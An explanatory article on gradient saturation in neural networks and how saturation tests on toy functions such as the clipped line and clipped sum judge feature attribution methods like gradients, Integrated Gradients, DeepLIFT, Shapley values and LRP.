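# Gradient saturation as a unit test for feature attribution methods

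## What is gradient saturation?

Gradient saturation occurs when a model's output stops responding to small changes in an input, even though that input helped to produce the output. For example, let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function equals x between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2, the output is 1, and x alone raised it there from 0, because the function has no other input. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. A method that measures the importance of x by that slope will therefore wrongly give x no credit for the output.

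*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used this function, the "clipped line", with the same two values of x. The paper is about feature attribution, which means scoring each input of a model for its part in one particular output. Many attribution methods start from slopes, so they can give misleading scores when part of the function is flat. A saturation test applies a method to a small function of this kind and checks the resulting scores.

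### Models, features and gradients

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a number. A feature might be the brightness of one pixel, a patient's blood pressure, or a 1 or 0 that marks whether a DNA sequence has the letter G at some position. The output might be a price or the probability that a photograph shows a camera.

A neural network is a model made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve called the activation function. One of the most popular activation functions, ReLU (rectified linear unit), is flat at 0 for negative sums and has slope 1 for positive ones. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a sum z, is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 0.25. By z = 5 its value is 0.993 and its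 slope has dropped below 0.007.

For a function of one variable, the gradient is the ordinary derivative taught in school. With several features, each feature has its own slope, called a partial derivative, which is how fast the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes at one chosen input. Computing it takes little compute, since standard software gets the whole list in a single backward pass through the network.

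### What attribution is for, and why it needs a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan. Seeing which part of the image led to the prediction helps the doctor judge when to trust it. Developers use the same kind of score to debug a network, or to extract a rule from it that they can write down and use elsewhere.

The use of gradients for attribution comes from linear models. For example, the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ outputs 22 at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5. Multiplying each coefficient by its input gives 12 and 10, which add up to that output. This works because the slope of a linear model is the same everywhere, so slope times distance gives the whole change in output. A deep network's gradient is the natural counterpart of those coefficients, but it varies from place to place, and its value at the input may be unrelated to the slopes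 on the path to that input.

Local sensitivity is how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Contribution is a feature's share of the change in the output since some starting point. In a linear model, contribution equals local sensitivity multiplied by the distance from the starting point. This relationship fails under saturation. On the clipped line at x = 2, the local sensitivity is 0 and the contribution is 1. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to report the local sensitivity as the contribution.

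The starting point is the baseline, an input that represents the feature's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest an all-black picture for an image network and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call the baseline the reference and suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used all zeros, the value of the empty background. For DNA they used either the expected frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

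The choice of baseline can change the correct attribution completely. On the clipped line, the output at x = 2 is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0, so the attribution should account for a rise of 1. With a baseline of 1.5, the output is 1 at both points, so the correct score is 0.

### Exact and approximate saturation

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) defines saturation as a flattening of the prediction near the input, which makes the gradient there tiny. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, also requires that the output depend on the feature over a wider range.

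That condition matters because a feature that the model ignores also has a gradient of zero, so a zero gradient doesn't show whether the model used a feature. If the clipped line had a second input that the formula never uses, both inputs would have slope 0 at x = 2, although the first produced the entire output.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can be exactly 0 throughout a region of inputs. The standard example with two features is the clipped sum, min(1, x₁ + x₂), for non-negative inputs. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the output is 1. Both partial derivatives are 0 there, as they are wherever the inputs sum to more than 1. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that setting one input to 0 and measuring the change in output, which doesn't require gradients, also fails on this example. The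 output stays at 1 because the other input is enough to keep it there.

A plateau can lie at the bottom of a function as well as at the top. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the point where both inputs are 0. The output and gradient are both 0 there, and the output stays at 0 until the inputs sum to more than 2. Whether the gradient misses a contribution depends again on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 0), there is no contribution to miss, because the inputs haven't changed. If it is (2, 2), the change in the inputs lowers the output from 2 to 0, but the gradient at (0, 0) is still 0 and so misses their contribution.

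The slope of a smooth activation function shrinks without ever reaching zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* describes these functions as "near-flat". Sarpong and Commey illustrate this approximate saturation with 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, measured from a baseline of 0. The output has risen by 0.993, and the slope has fallen to 0.034. Multiplying the slope by the input, which is 1, gives 0.034, about a thirtieth of the true change. The table compares this function with the clipped line.

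| x | Clipped line: output | Clipped line: slope | 1 − e^(−5x): output | 1 − e^(−5x): slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 1 | undefined (corner) | 0.993 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 |

In the smooth case, gradients are small but not zero, so saturation is sometimes harmless if only the order of the features matters. Suppose the only saturated unit is a sigmoid at the end of the model, as in sigmoid(4x₁ + 2x₂) with both inputs at 1. The gradient is about 0.010 for x₁ and 0.005 for x₂. Both are far too small to account for the output's rise from 0.5 to nearly 1 as the inputs go from 0 to 1, but their ratio is still two to one because the flat sigmoid shrinks every slope by the same factor.

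Saturation that affects some features more than others can change their ranking. For example, the function 1 − e^(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂ adds a small unsaturated term to the exponential. The two terms do not interact, so when both inputs are 1, x₁ contributes 0.993 and x₂ contributes 0.1. The slopes are 0.034 and 0.1, so a ranking by gradient puts x₂ first even though it contributes less. A test that checks only for a non-zero score would not detect this error.

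The two kinds of saturation are also less distinct in computer arithmetic than in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid σ(z) rounds to exactly 1 by about z = 18, so a program that computes its slope as σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) returns exactly 0.

Gradient saturation occurs in real classifiers on their most confident predictions. *Null importance* (2026) applies several attribution methods to a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. One of them is the saliency map, which shows the gradient at each pixel. The maps were close to zero for the correctly classified digits to which the network gave the highest probabilities, and the paper traces this to saturated activations in the final layer.

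### Where the problem and the test come from

Researchers knew that saturation interferes with training before they found that it also interferes with explanation. A network learns by following gradients. In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues cite 2010 work by Glorot and Bengio on how saturation keeps a network from reaching a good solution.

The complaint about attribution dates from 2016, when Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues observed in *Not Just A Black Box*, the preprint that introduced DeepLIFT, that a ReLU has zero gradient when it is off, even though its being off can carry information. They gave the example of a small network with two inputs, each with a baseline of 0. The output is 0.5 at the baseline and 0.1 when both inputs are −1, but at −1 both gradients are 0 because one ReLU has switched off. They raised the same worry about sigmoid and tanh units (tanh is a similar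 S-shaped curve, running from −1 to 1), which act as gates in the memory cells of recurrent networks. A gate that is fully open or fully shut may strongly affect the output even though its slope is almost zero.

Later that year, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* credited the preprint with reporting the problem and argued from experiments on an image-recognition network that it was widespread in practice. Each team published a follow-up to its own work in 2017, and the toy functions still in use come from those two papers. The clipped line is from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and the clipped sum is from the revised account of DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues.

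We know what a toy function computes, so we can tell when a wrong attribution is the method's fault. When an attribution on a large trained network looks wrong, the method may have failed, or the network may be relying on something odd. Sundararajan and colleagues said in 2017 that every empirical evaluation they could think of had this problem, and they turned to axioms instead. Others kept to experiments but designed the network themselves, so that they knew in advance what it used. *AttributionLab* (2023) takes this approach, presents its tests as a "sanity check", and warns that evaluating only on designed networks might be biased.

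In software engineering, a unit test is a short automatic check that runs one piece of a program on an input whose correct output the programmer already knows. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to attribution with a benchmark that pairs small synthetic datasets with models, many of them built by hand. It compares each pair to a unit test that isolates a single type of behaviour. None of the pairs it describes is named for saturation. The closest is a hand-built model with conflicting features, in which one input cancels another and so pushes the gradients of the hidden units to zero. But the clipped line and the clipped sum fit the description of a unit test well, because each is a few symbols long, does one thing, and makes it clear what the model computed.

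### Five ways to compute a score

Most of the argument about saturation concerns five methods or families of methods. The plain gradient method scores a feature by the slope at the input, sometimes ignoring the sign. Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, or by its difference from the baseline. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the feature's difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT passes credit backwards through the network one unit at a time, using each unit's change from the baseline instead of a derivative. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is its average effect when the features are switched one at a time from baseline to actual value, taken over every possible order.

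## How is a saturation test built, and what is its right answer?

A saturation test consists of a model with a known formula, an input on the plateau, a baseline off it, an answer key and a tolerance. The simplest example uses the clipped line, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, and takes a few lines of code. The answer key is a score of 1 for x, and a tolerance of 0.05 accepts anything from 0.95 to 1.05.

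*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from tests of this general kind. Each test has a dataset, a model to explain and an assertion about the explanation. The test runs the attribution method from end to end without checking its intermediate steps, so the same test works for many methods, but a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. That matters less for saturation tests, because the models are small enough to repeat a method's calculation by hand.

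Two networks can compute the same function with different units. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a method should give both networks the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. DeepLIFT doesn't always meet this requirement, so a test of DeepLIFT has to specify the network as well as the function.

### Five cases

The rest of the discussion uses five cases. Every feature has a baseline of 0, and σ stands for the sigmoid.

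| Case | Function | Input | Output at baseline | Output at input | Slopes at input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clipped sum, equal inputs | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Clipped sum, unequal inputs | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (2, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Clipped difference | min(1, x₁ − x₂) | (4, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Sigmoid of a sum | σ(x₁ + x₂) | (5, 5) | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 each |

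The clipped line has only one feature, so the credit doesn't have to be divided. The clipped sum adds a second feature with the same effect as the first, and at (1, 1) either one alone would bring the output to 1. At (2, 0.5), x₁ alone would still bring the output to 1, but x₂ alone would bring it only to 0.5.

The clipped difference subtracts x₂ from x₁ and caps the result at 1. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ + x₂). At (4, 1) the difference is 3, well above the cap, so the opposing effect of x₂ doesn't show in the output. The function has no lower limit, and at (0, 1) its value is −1.

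The sigmoid case checks approximate saturation. Its output at the baseline is 0.5, so the features have a change of about 0.5 to share.

All five inputs are away from any corner. The clipped line bends at x = 1, so it has no derivative there, and a program returns whichever slope its developers chose. A test at that point would partly check a software convention.

### Answer keys from weak to strong

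The weakest standard for a right answer requires only a non-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues state it as an axiom called Sensitivity(a). If the baseline and the input differ in exactly one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The clipped line at x = 2 meets both conditions, so a score of 0 for x breaks the axiom, but scores of 0.001 and −50 both satisfy it.

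Sensitivity(a) also doesn't apply to the other four cases, because two features change in each of them. A tester can sometimes make it apply by moving the baseline. At (2, 0.5), a baseline of (0, 0.5) leaves only x₁ different, and the output rises from 0.5 to 1, so x₁ must get a non-zero score. This doesn't work at (1, 1), the standard two-feature example of saturation. With a baseline of (0, 1), the output is already 1, so the example can't show that a method violates Sensitivity(a), the standard axiom about saturation.

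Sarpong and Commey are careful about this limit on the axiom, but in one passage they wrongly give the plain gradient as an example of a method that satisfies Sensitivity(a). The clipped line is a counterexample, and their own table of methods and axioms correctly leaves that entry blank.

Completeness, a stronger criterion, requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues call the same property summation-to-delta, and game theorists call it efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as a check that a method accounts for the whole output, which matters most when people use the output as a number, as in their example of a model that estimates insurance premiums.

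With one feature, completeness determines the score, so x must get 1 on the clipped line, and Sensitivity(a) follows. With two features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. At (1, 1), the scores (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (7, −6) all satisfy completeness because each pair adds up to 1. Sarpong and Commey note that completeness then guarantees only that at least one feature has a non-zero score.

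Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, satisfy completeness by construction (proved later), so a completeness test mainly checks the software. If the scores don't add up, the program has a bug or its numerical approximation is too coarse.

Symmetry constrains how a method divides the total among the features. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the function's output. If they also have equal values at both the input and the baseline, a symmetry-preserving method gives them equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a sigmoid of a sum, as in the fifth case but with inputs of 1. The rule also applies to the clipped sum at (1, 1), but not at (2, 0.5), where the inputs differ even though the function is still symmetric.

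Symmetry works as an answer key for a saturation test only when combined with completeness, because a method that gives both features 0 also satisfies symmetry. Together, the two keys allow only one answer at (1, 1), which is 0.5 for each feature. The table lists what each key can be used to check.

| Case | Sensitivity(a) | Completeness | Symmetry | What the keys determine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
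| Clipped line at 2 | x non-zero | total of 1 | does not apply | x gets 1 |
| Clipped sum at (1, 1) | does not apply | total of 1 | equal scores | 0.5 each |
| Clipped sum at (2, 0.5) | does not apply | total of 1 | does not apply | the total only |
| Clipped difference at (4, 1) | does not apply | total of 1 | does not apply | the total only |
| Sigmoid at (5, 5) | does not apply | total of 0.49995 | equal scores | 0.24998 each |

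A method that ignores how the model works and divides the change in output equally among the features could pass everything in this table. It gets 1 on the clipped line, 0.5 for each feature at (1, 1), and the right total everywhere else. To catch it, a tester can add an input x₃ that the formula never uses and set it to 1. Equal division would give x₃ a third of the credit, but Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity(b) axiom requires a score of 0 for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.

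### Can a test demand exact values?

The strongest answer key gives an exact score for every feature. The weaker keys already determine those scores in three of the five cases. They don't for the clipped sum at (2, 0.5) or the clipped difference, where respectable methods give different scores, though each method's scores add up to 1. For the clipped sum, Integrated Gradients gives 0.8 to x₁ and 0.2 to x₂, while the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. For the clipped difference, Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and −1/3, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5.

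Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement for the function min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 3), measured from (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the entire change to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Although they were proposing Integrated Gradients, they wrote that preferring one result over the other seemed "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey caution that when two methods make different mathematical choices, their disagreement may reflect those choices instead of the model. Here the model and baseline are the same, and the methods differ in the path they take from the baseline to the input. A tester who uses 0.75 and 0.25 as the correct answer is therefore testing whether a method agrees with Shapley values.

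Belaid and colleagues' tests check for a pattern rather than exact scores, for example that one feature has the highest score, that a score is negative, or that two scores are equal. In one test, a model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and the test checks that the method gives the two symptoms equal importance.

Patterns suit the two cases that lack an agreed answer. On the clipped difference, raising x₂ never raises the output, so x₂ shouldn't get a positive score, but x₁ should. At (2, 0.5), x₁ should score at least as high as x₂, since the two features play the same role in the formula and x₁ has moved further. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values pass these checks. The equal division fails on the clipped difference because it gives x₂ +0.5.

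### How close does a score have to be?

A correct Integrated Gradients program may miss the exact answer slightly because it estimates the average slope from a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of gradient calculations at 20 to 300. On the clipped line, the slope at each point is either 1 or 0 and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so one point on the wrong side of the corner shifts the score by 0.1 with 20 points and by about 0.007 with 300. A tolerance of 0.05 could fail a correct program that uses 20 points.

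Attribution methods that sample at random give results that vary between runs. Belaid and colleagues run each experiment once without fixing the random seed, because they want to reproduce what an ordinary user would see. A saturation test run this way needs a wider tolerance than one that averages many runs.

The tolerance also has to be small relative to the change in output. In the sigmoid case, each feature should get 0.24998, but gradient times input gives each about 0.0002. A tolerance of 0.3 would be harmless for an output in the hundreds, but here even a score of zero would pass. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the total change avoids this.

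Some benchmarks report a degree of success instead of a pass or a failure. Belaid and colleagues grade each test from 0 to 1, counting a grade below 0.05 as a failure and a grade from 0.05 up to 0.95 as a partial failure. If a saturation test graded a method by the share of the output change that its scores recover, gradient times input would get about 0.001 in the sigmoid case and clearly fail, even though both its scores are non-zero.

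Lee and colleagues use the mean squared error between a method's scores and the key in most of their tests with exact keys. Different kinds of mistake can produce the same error. At (1, 1), where the key is 0.5 for each feature, a method that scores both features 0 has a mean squared error of 0.25, and so does one that scores them 1 and 0. The first method leaves out the whole contribution, while the second includes all of it but divides it wrongly between the features. Reporting the sum of the scores alongside the error would distinguish the two.

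### A key that makes zero correct

The answer keys so far come from axioms, but a tester can also get one by experiment, setting a feature to its baseline and recording how much the model's output falls. In XAI-Units, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the usual key for feature i is the model's output at the input minus its output after setting feature i alone to 0. They call this ablation.

Ablation gives the expected answer on the clipped line, where setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. On the clipped sum at (1, 1), removing either feature alone changes nothing, so the answer key is 0 for both. A method that reports two zeros, as the gradient does, gets a perfect mark, and a method that reports 0.5 for each is marked wrong. XAI-Units doesn't include the clipped sum, but applying its usual rule gives this result. The next table applies the rule to all five cases.

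| Case | Ablation key | Total of the key | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped sum at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clipped sum at (2, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clipped difference at (4, 1) | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sigmoid at (5, 5) | 0.0066 each | 0.0133 | 0.49995 |

Ablation satisfies completeness only on the clipped line. Its total is too low when the features can substitute for each other. On the clipped difference its total is too high, because with x₁ removed, x₂ lowers the output to −1.

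*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) describes a family of requirements, called Sensitivity-n, that includes both keys. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, their scores add up to the fall in output when all n are set to 0 together. This is the ablation key when n = 1, and completeness with a baseline of 0 when n is the total number of features. At (1, 1), the ablation key requires two scores of 0 and completeness requires a total of 1, so no method can satisfy both. Ancona and colleagues also prove that none of the methods they compare, which include Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and one form of DeepLIFT, satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear or behaves as if it were.

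XAI-Units departs from simple ablation where features interact. In its test of conflicting features, Lee and colleagues remove the cancelling feature first and then the feature it cancels, and credit each with the change its removal causes. In their interaction test, they remove the continuous feature before the categorical one. Removing features in sequence makes the credits add up to the full change, but each feature's credit can depend on the order. At (1, 1), the first feature removed would get 0 and the second would get 1. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values, 0.5 each.

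For the logical operations AND and OR, Lee and colleagues use another rule. Their Boolean inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, so 0 isn't a valid input and can't serve as the baseline. When the output is true, they compare the input with one in which every feature is false, and divide the change in output equally among the features that differ. For OR with both inputs true, the output rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2, so each input gets 1.

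OR with both inputs true is a saturated case, because either input alone would make the output true. If true is 1 and false is 0, min(1, x₁ + x₂) computes OR, so this case is the clipped sum at (1, 1). The benchmark's Boolean rule would give each feature 0.5 there, while its ablation rule would give each feature 0. The gradient is also 0 at that point, so it would fail under the Boolean rule and pass under ablation.

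The Boolean rule gives equal shares to all the features that differ, however far each has moved, so it isn't useful at (2, 0.5). The formula as printed also has a sign problem. When the output is false, it divides a negative change by a negative count, so the features that made the output false get positive scores. Lee and colleagues give no exact answer key for longer logical formulas because they found it difficult to define a baseline for such formulas.

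Ablation reasonably tests whether the model would still give this output without the feature, but a model may still use a feature it doesn't need. The same problem occurs with large models. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about long documents, compares masking one region that contains a fact with masking every copy of it. For 41–56% of the items concerned, masking one region made it look unnecessary, although the answer changed once all the copies were masked. When the document contained another copy, Qwen2.5-VL kept its correct answer 86.2% of the time after losing the annotated region, compared with 15.7% on control items.

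### Local sensitivity or contribution?

Belaid and colleagues accept only "undebatable" tests, which excludes any test where two opposite explanations could both be correct. The clipped sum at (1, 1) meets that standard only if the test states what the score should measure. Both features have a local sensitivity of zero there, but their contributions can't both be zero because together they have to account for a rise of 1 in the output.

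Ancona and colleagues draw the same distinction but use the terms local and global attribution. These terms can be confusing because "global" attribution still explains a single prediction, and Sarpong and Commey call any explanation of a single prediction "local".

The paper's example is a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. An investor deciding where to put one more dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which the first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second contribution, but its total requires $10,000.) The first investment ranks higher by contribution even though the second ranks higher by slope, and both rankings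 are correct.

A plateau widens the gap between how much an investment contributes and how much another dollar in it would add. Suppose the second investment pays a return only on the first $500. It then contributes $5,000 to the final capital, but another dollar in it adds nothing. The investor needs the contribution to understand the result, and the effect of another dollar to decide what to do next.

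Local sensitivity is the right measure for someone who wants to change an output or find out how fragile it is. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations, which are minimal changes to an input that disrupt a model's output. Local sensitivity also needs no baseline, whereas contributions depend on one. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model x₁x₂ has an output of 1 at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. From (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. The slopes at (1, 1) are both 1, whichever baseline is used. But a slope of zero is a weak guarantee of stability. The clipped line has a slope of zero at both 1.001 and 2, but at 1.001 reducing the input by 0.002 is enough to change the output.

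Contribution is the better measure for someone who wants to know why a model produced its output. Ancona and colleagues consider it what people usually want from an explanation. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the lack of a reference a limitation of plain gradients, which describe behaviour at one point and ignore how the output behaves over a range of inputs. On a plateau, the gradient is zero for every part of a scan, so a doctor can't learn from it which part led to the diagnosis.

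I think the case for treating an attribution score as a measure of contribution is stronger when the score is presented as an explanation of a prediction. Saturation tests make sense only if the score is meant to measure contribution.

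## Why do gradients and gradient times input score zero?

The gradient is zero on the clipped sum's plateau because backpropagation multiplies slopes together, and one of them is zero. The network computes z = 1 − x₁ − x₂, then h = ReLU(z), then the output y = 1 − h. At (1, 1), z is −1, h is 0 and y is 1. Backpropagation starts at the output with a signal of 1 and multiplies it by the slope of each step on the way back:

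1. The output falls by 1 for each rise of 1 in h, so the signal at h is 1 × −1 = −1.
2. The ReLU is flat at z = −1, so the signal at z is −1 × 0 = 0.
3. z falls by 1 for each rise of 1 in either input, so each input gets 0 × −1 = 0.

At (0.25, 0.25), which is off the plateau, only the second step differs. There z is 0.5, so the ReLU has slope 1 and passes the signal of −1 back unchanged. Each input then gets −1 × −1 = 1, which is the correct slope.

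*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes its saliency maps with a single backward pass of this kind through an image classifier. Maps like these often show the absolute value of each slope, which is still zero when the slope is zero.

### Multiplying by the input

When the gradient is 0, gradient times input is also 0, whatever the input. On the clipped difference at (4, 1), x₁ gets 4 × 0 = 0 even though it is far from the baseline.

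In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient times input as a linear estimate (a first-order Taylor approximation) of how the output changes when the input is set to zero. The method assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way back to the baseline. At (1, 1) the slope is zero, so the method predicts an output of 1 at the baseline, where the true output is 0.

In the sigmoid case, the scores are close to zero but not exactly zero. At (5, 5) the sum is 10 and the sigmoid's slope is 0.99995 × 0.000045, or about 0.000045. Multiplying by 5 gives each feature a score of about 0.0002, although the output has risen by almost 0.5. Larger inputs make the shortfall worse, because the slope shrinks roughly exponentially while the input grows only linearly.

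| Each input | Slope | Gradient times input, total | Actual rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.49995 |

One easy repair for the sigmoid case is to scale up both scores until they add up to 0.49995, which gives the correct 0.24998 each. This fails on the clipped sum, where both scores are exactly 0 and stay 0 however much they are scaled.

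The other repair is to explain the sum inside the sigmoid instead of the sigmoid's output, as Shrikumar and colleagues did when they computed gradient times input for their comparisons. The sum has a slope of 1 with respect to each feature, so each feature gets 5. But these scores add up to the change of 10 in the sum, not the change of 0.5 in the output. The repair also works only if the flat step is the last one, so it fails for the clipped sum, where the flat unit is in the middle of the network.

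### The jump at the edge of the plateau

The clipped sum plateaus once the inputs add up to 1. Raising the total from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the output by only 0.01 but turns the ReLU off.

| Input | Output | Each slope | Gradient times input, each | Correct score, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.495, 0.495) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| (0.505, 0.505) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Gradient times input gives exactly the right attributions outside the saturated region and zero inside it. A tester who tried only an unsaturated input would conclude that the method works.

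The jump can also give a feature too much credit. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a single ReLU with output ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the slope is 1, so x gets a score of 10.01, about a thousand times the actual change in output from a baseline of 0. Gradient times input assigns the remaining −10 to the constant, which most attribution maps leave out.

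### Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks

Two older methods for visualising image networks use the same backward pass as the gradient except at the ReLUs. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive. A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, ignores that input and blocks negative backward signals. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. It blocks the backward signal if either the signal or the ReLU's input is negative. They wanted sharper pictures of what activates a unit, and they note that neither method computes a true gradient.

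Both methods give 0 on the clipped sum at (1, 1) because the ReLU's input is −1. They also give 0 at (0.25, 0.25), where nothing is saturated and the gradient is correct. Saturation therefore can't be the only reason they fail, and a tester needs a second input outside the saturated region to find this out.

The result also depends on how the network computes the function. The clipped sum also equals ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1) both ReLUs are on, and their slopes of +1 and −1 cancel, so the gradient is 0. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal and keeps the positive one, so each input gets 1. The table gives the signal that reaches each input.

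| Method | A ReLU passes the signal if | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) at (0.25, 0.25) | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) at (1, 1) | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) at (0.25, 0.25) | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | its input was positive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the second network, both methods would pass a test that requires only non-zero scores. But their scores add up to 2 while the output rose by 1, so both methods would fail a completeness test.

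Sundararajan and colleagues prove that deconvnets and guided backpropagation violate Sensitivity(a) with a different network, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The gradient for x₂ is correctly −1, but both methods give x₂ a score of 0 because the signal passed back to its ReLU is negative. In the main text, they attribute the failure to both methods passing signals only through ReLUs that are on. That is true of guided backpropagation but not of deconvnets, so the negative signal, which they describe in the appendix, is the better explanation.

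### Basic layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, is defined without derivatives. It first gives the output unit a "relevance" equal to the output. It then divides each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs and its bias, the constant in the unit's sum, in proportion to what each contributed to that sum. An input's contribution is its value times its weight.

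For the clipped sum at (1, 1), the output is the constant 1 minus h, and h is 0. The constant therefore receives all the relevance, and h and the two features that feed into it receive none. The relevance still adds up to the output, so a check of that total would pass if it included the constants.

At (0.495, 0.495), h is 0.01 and gets a relevance of −0.01. Each feature contributes −0.495 to the sum of 0.01, which is −49.5 times the sum, so each gets a relevance of −49.5 × −0.01 = 0.495. Gradient times input gives the same score.

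The match is exact under certain conditions, as Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, and Ancona and colleagues gave further proofs. The conditions are:

- The network's only nonlinear steps are ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values.
- Biases take their share of the relevance.
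- The small number ε, which LRP adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, is negligible.
- The relevance at the top equals the output's own value.

Ancona and colleagues explain the match by showing that LRP amounts to gradient times input with one change. Where the chain rule uses the slope of an activation function f at z, LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is on and both 0 when it is off.

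Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad because their proof covers only ReLUs and max-pooling. A unit that computes min(1, z) directly is also piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is 0 and its ratio of output to input is 0.5. LRP would therefore correctly give each feature 0.5 on the clipped sum at (1, 1), so whether LRP passes the test depends on which network computes the function.

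LRP's basic rule doesn't solve the sensitivity problem in a ReLU network. On Sundararajan and colleagues' clipped line at x = 2, the rule assigns all the relevance to the constant and 0 to x. This contradicts their claim that LRP, like DeepLIFT, deals with the problem by using a baseline and taking steps large enough to avoid flat regions.

In the sigmoid case, LRP has the opposite problem. The ratio at z = 10 is about 0.1, so each feature gets 0.49998. The scores add up to the whole output instead of its rise from the baseline, so they are twice as large as they should be. Ancona and colleagues point out that the ratio can also become extremely large when z is small. At (0.05, 0.05), each feature would get about 0.26, although the output has risen by only 0.025. They also found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoids.

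*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) analyses another LRP rule, the z⁺-rule, which passes back only positive contributions. On the clipped sum, h can only lower the output, so the features get 0 under this rule both on and off the plateau, as they do with guided backpropagation.

### Removing one feature at a time

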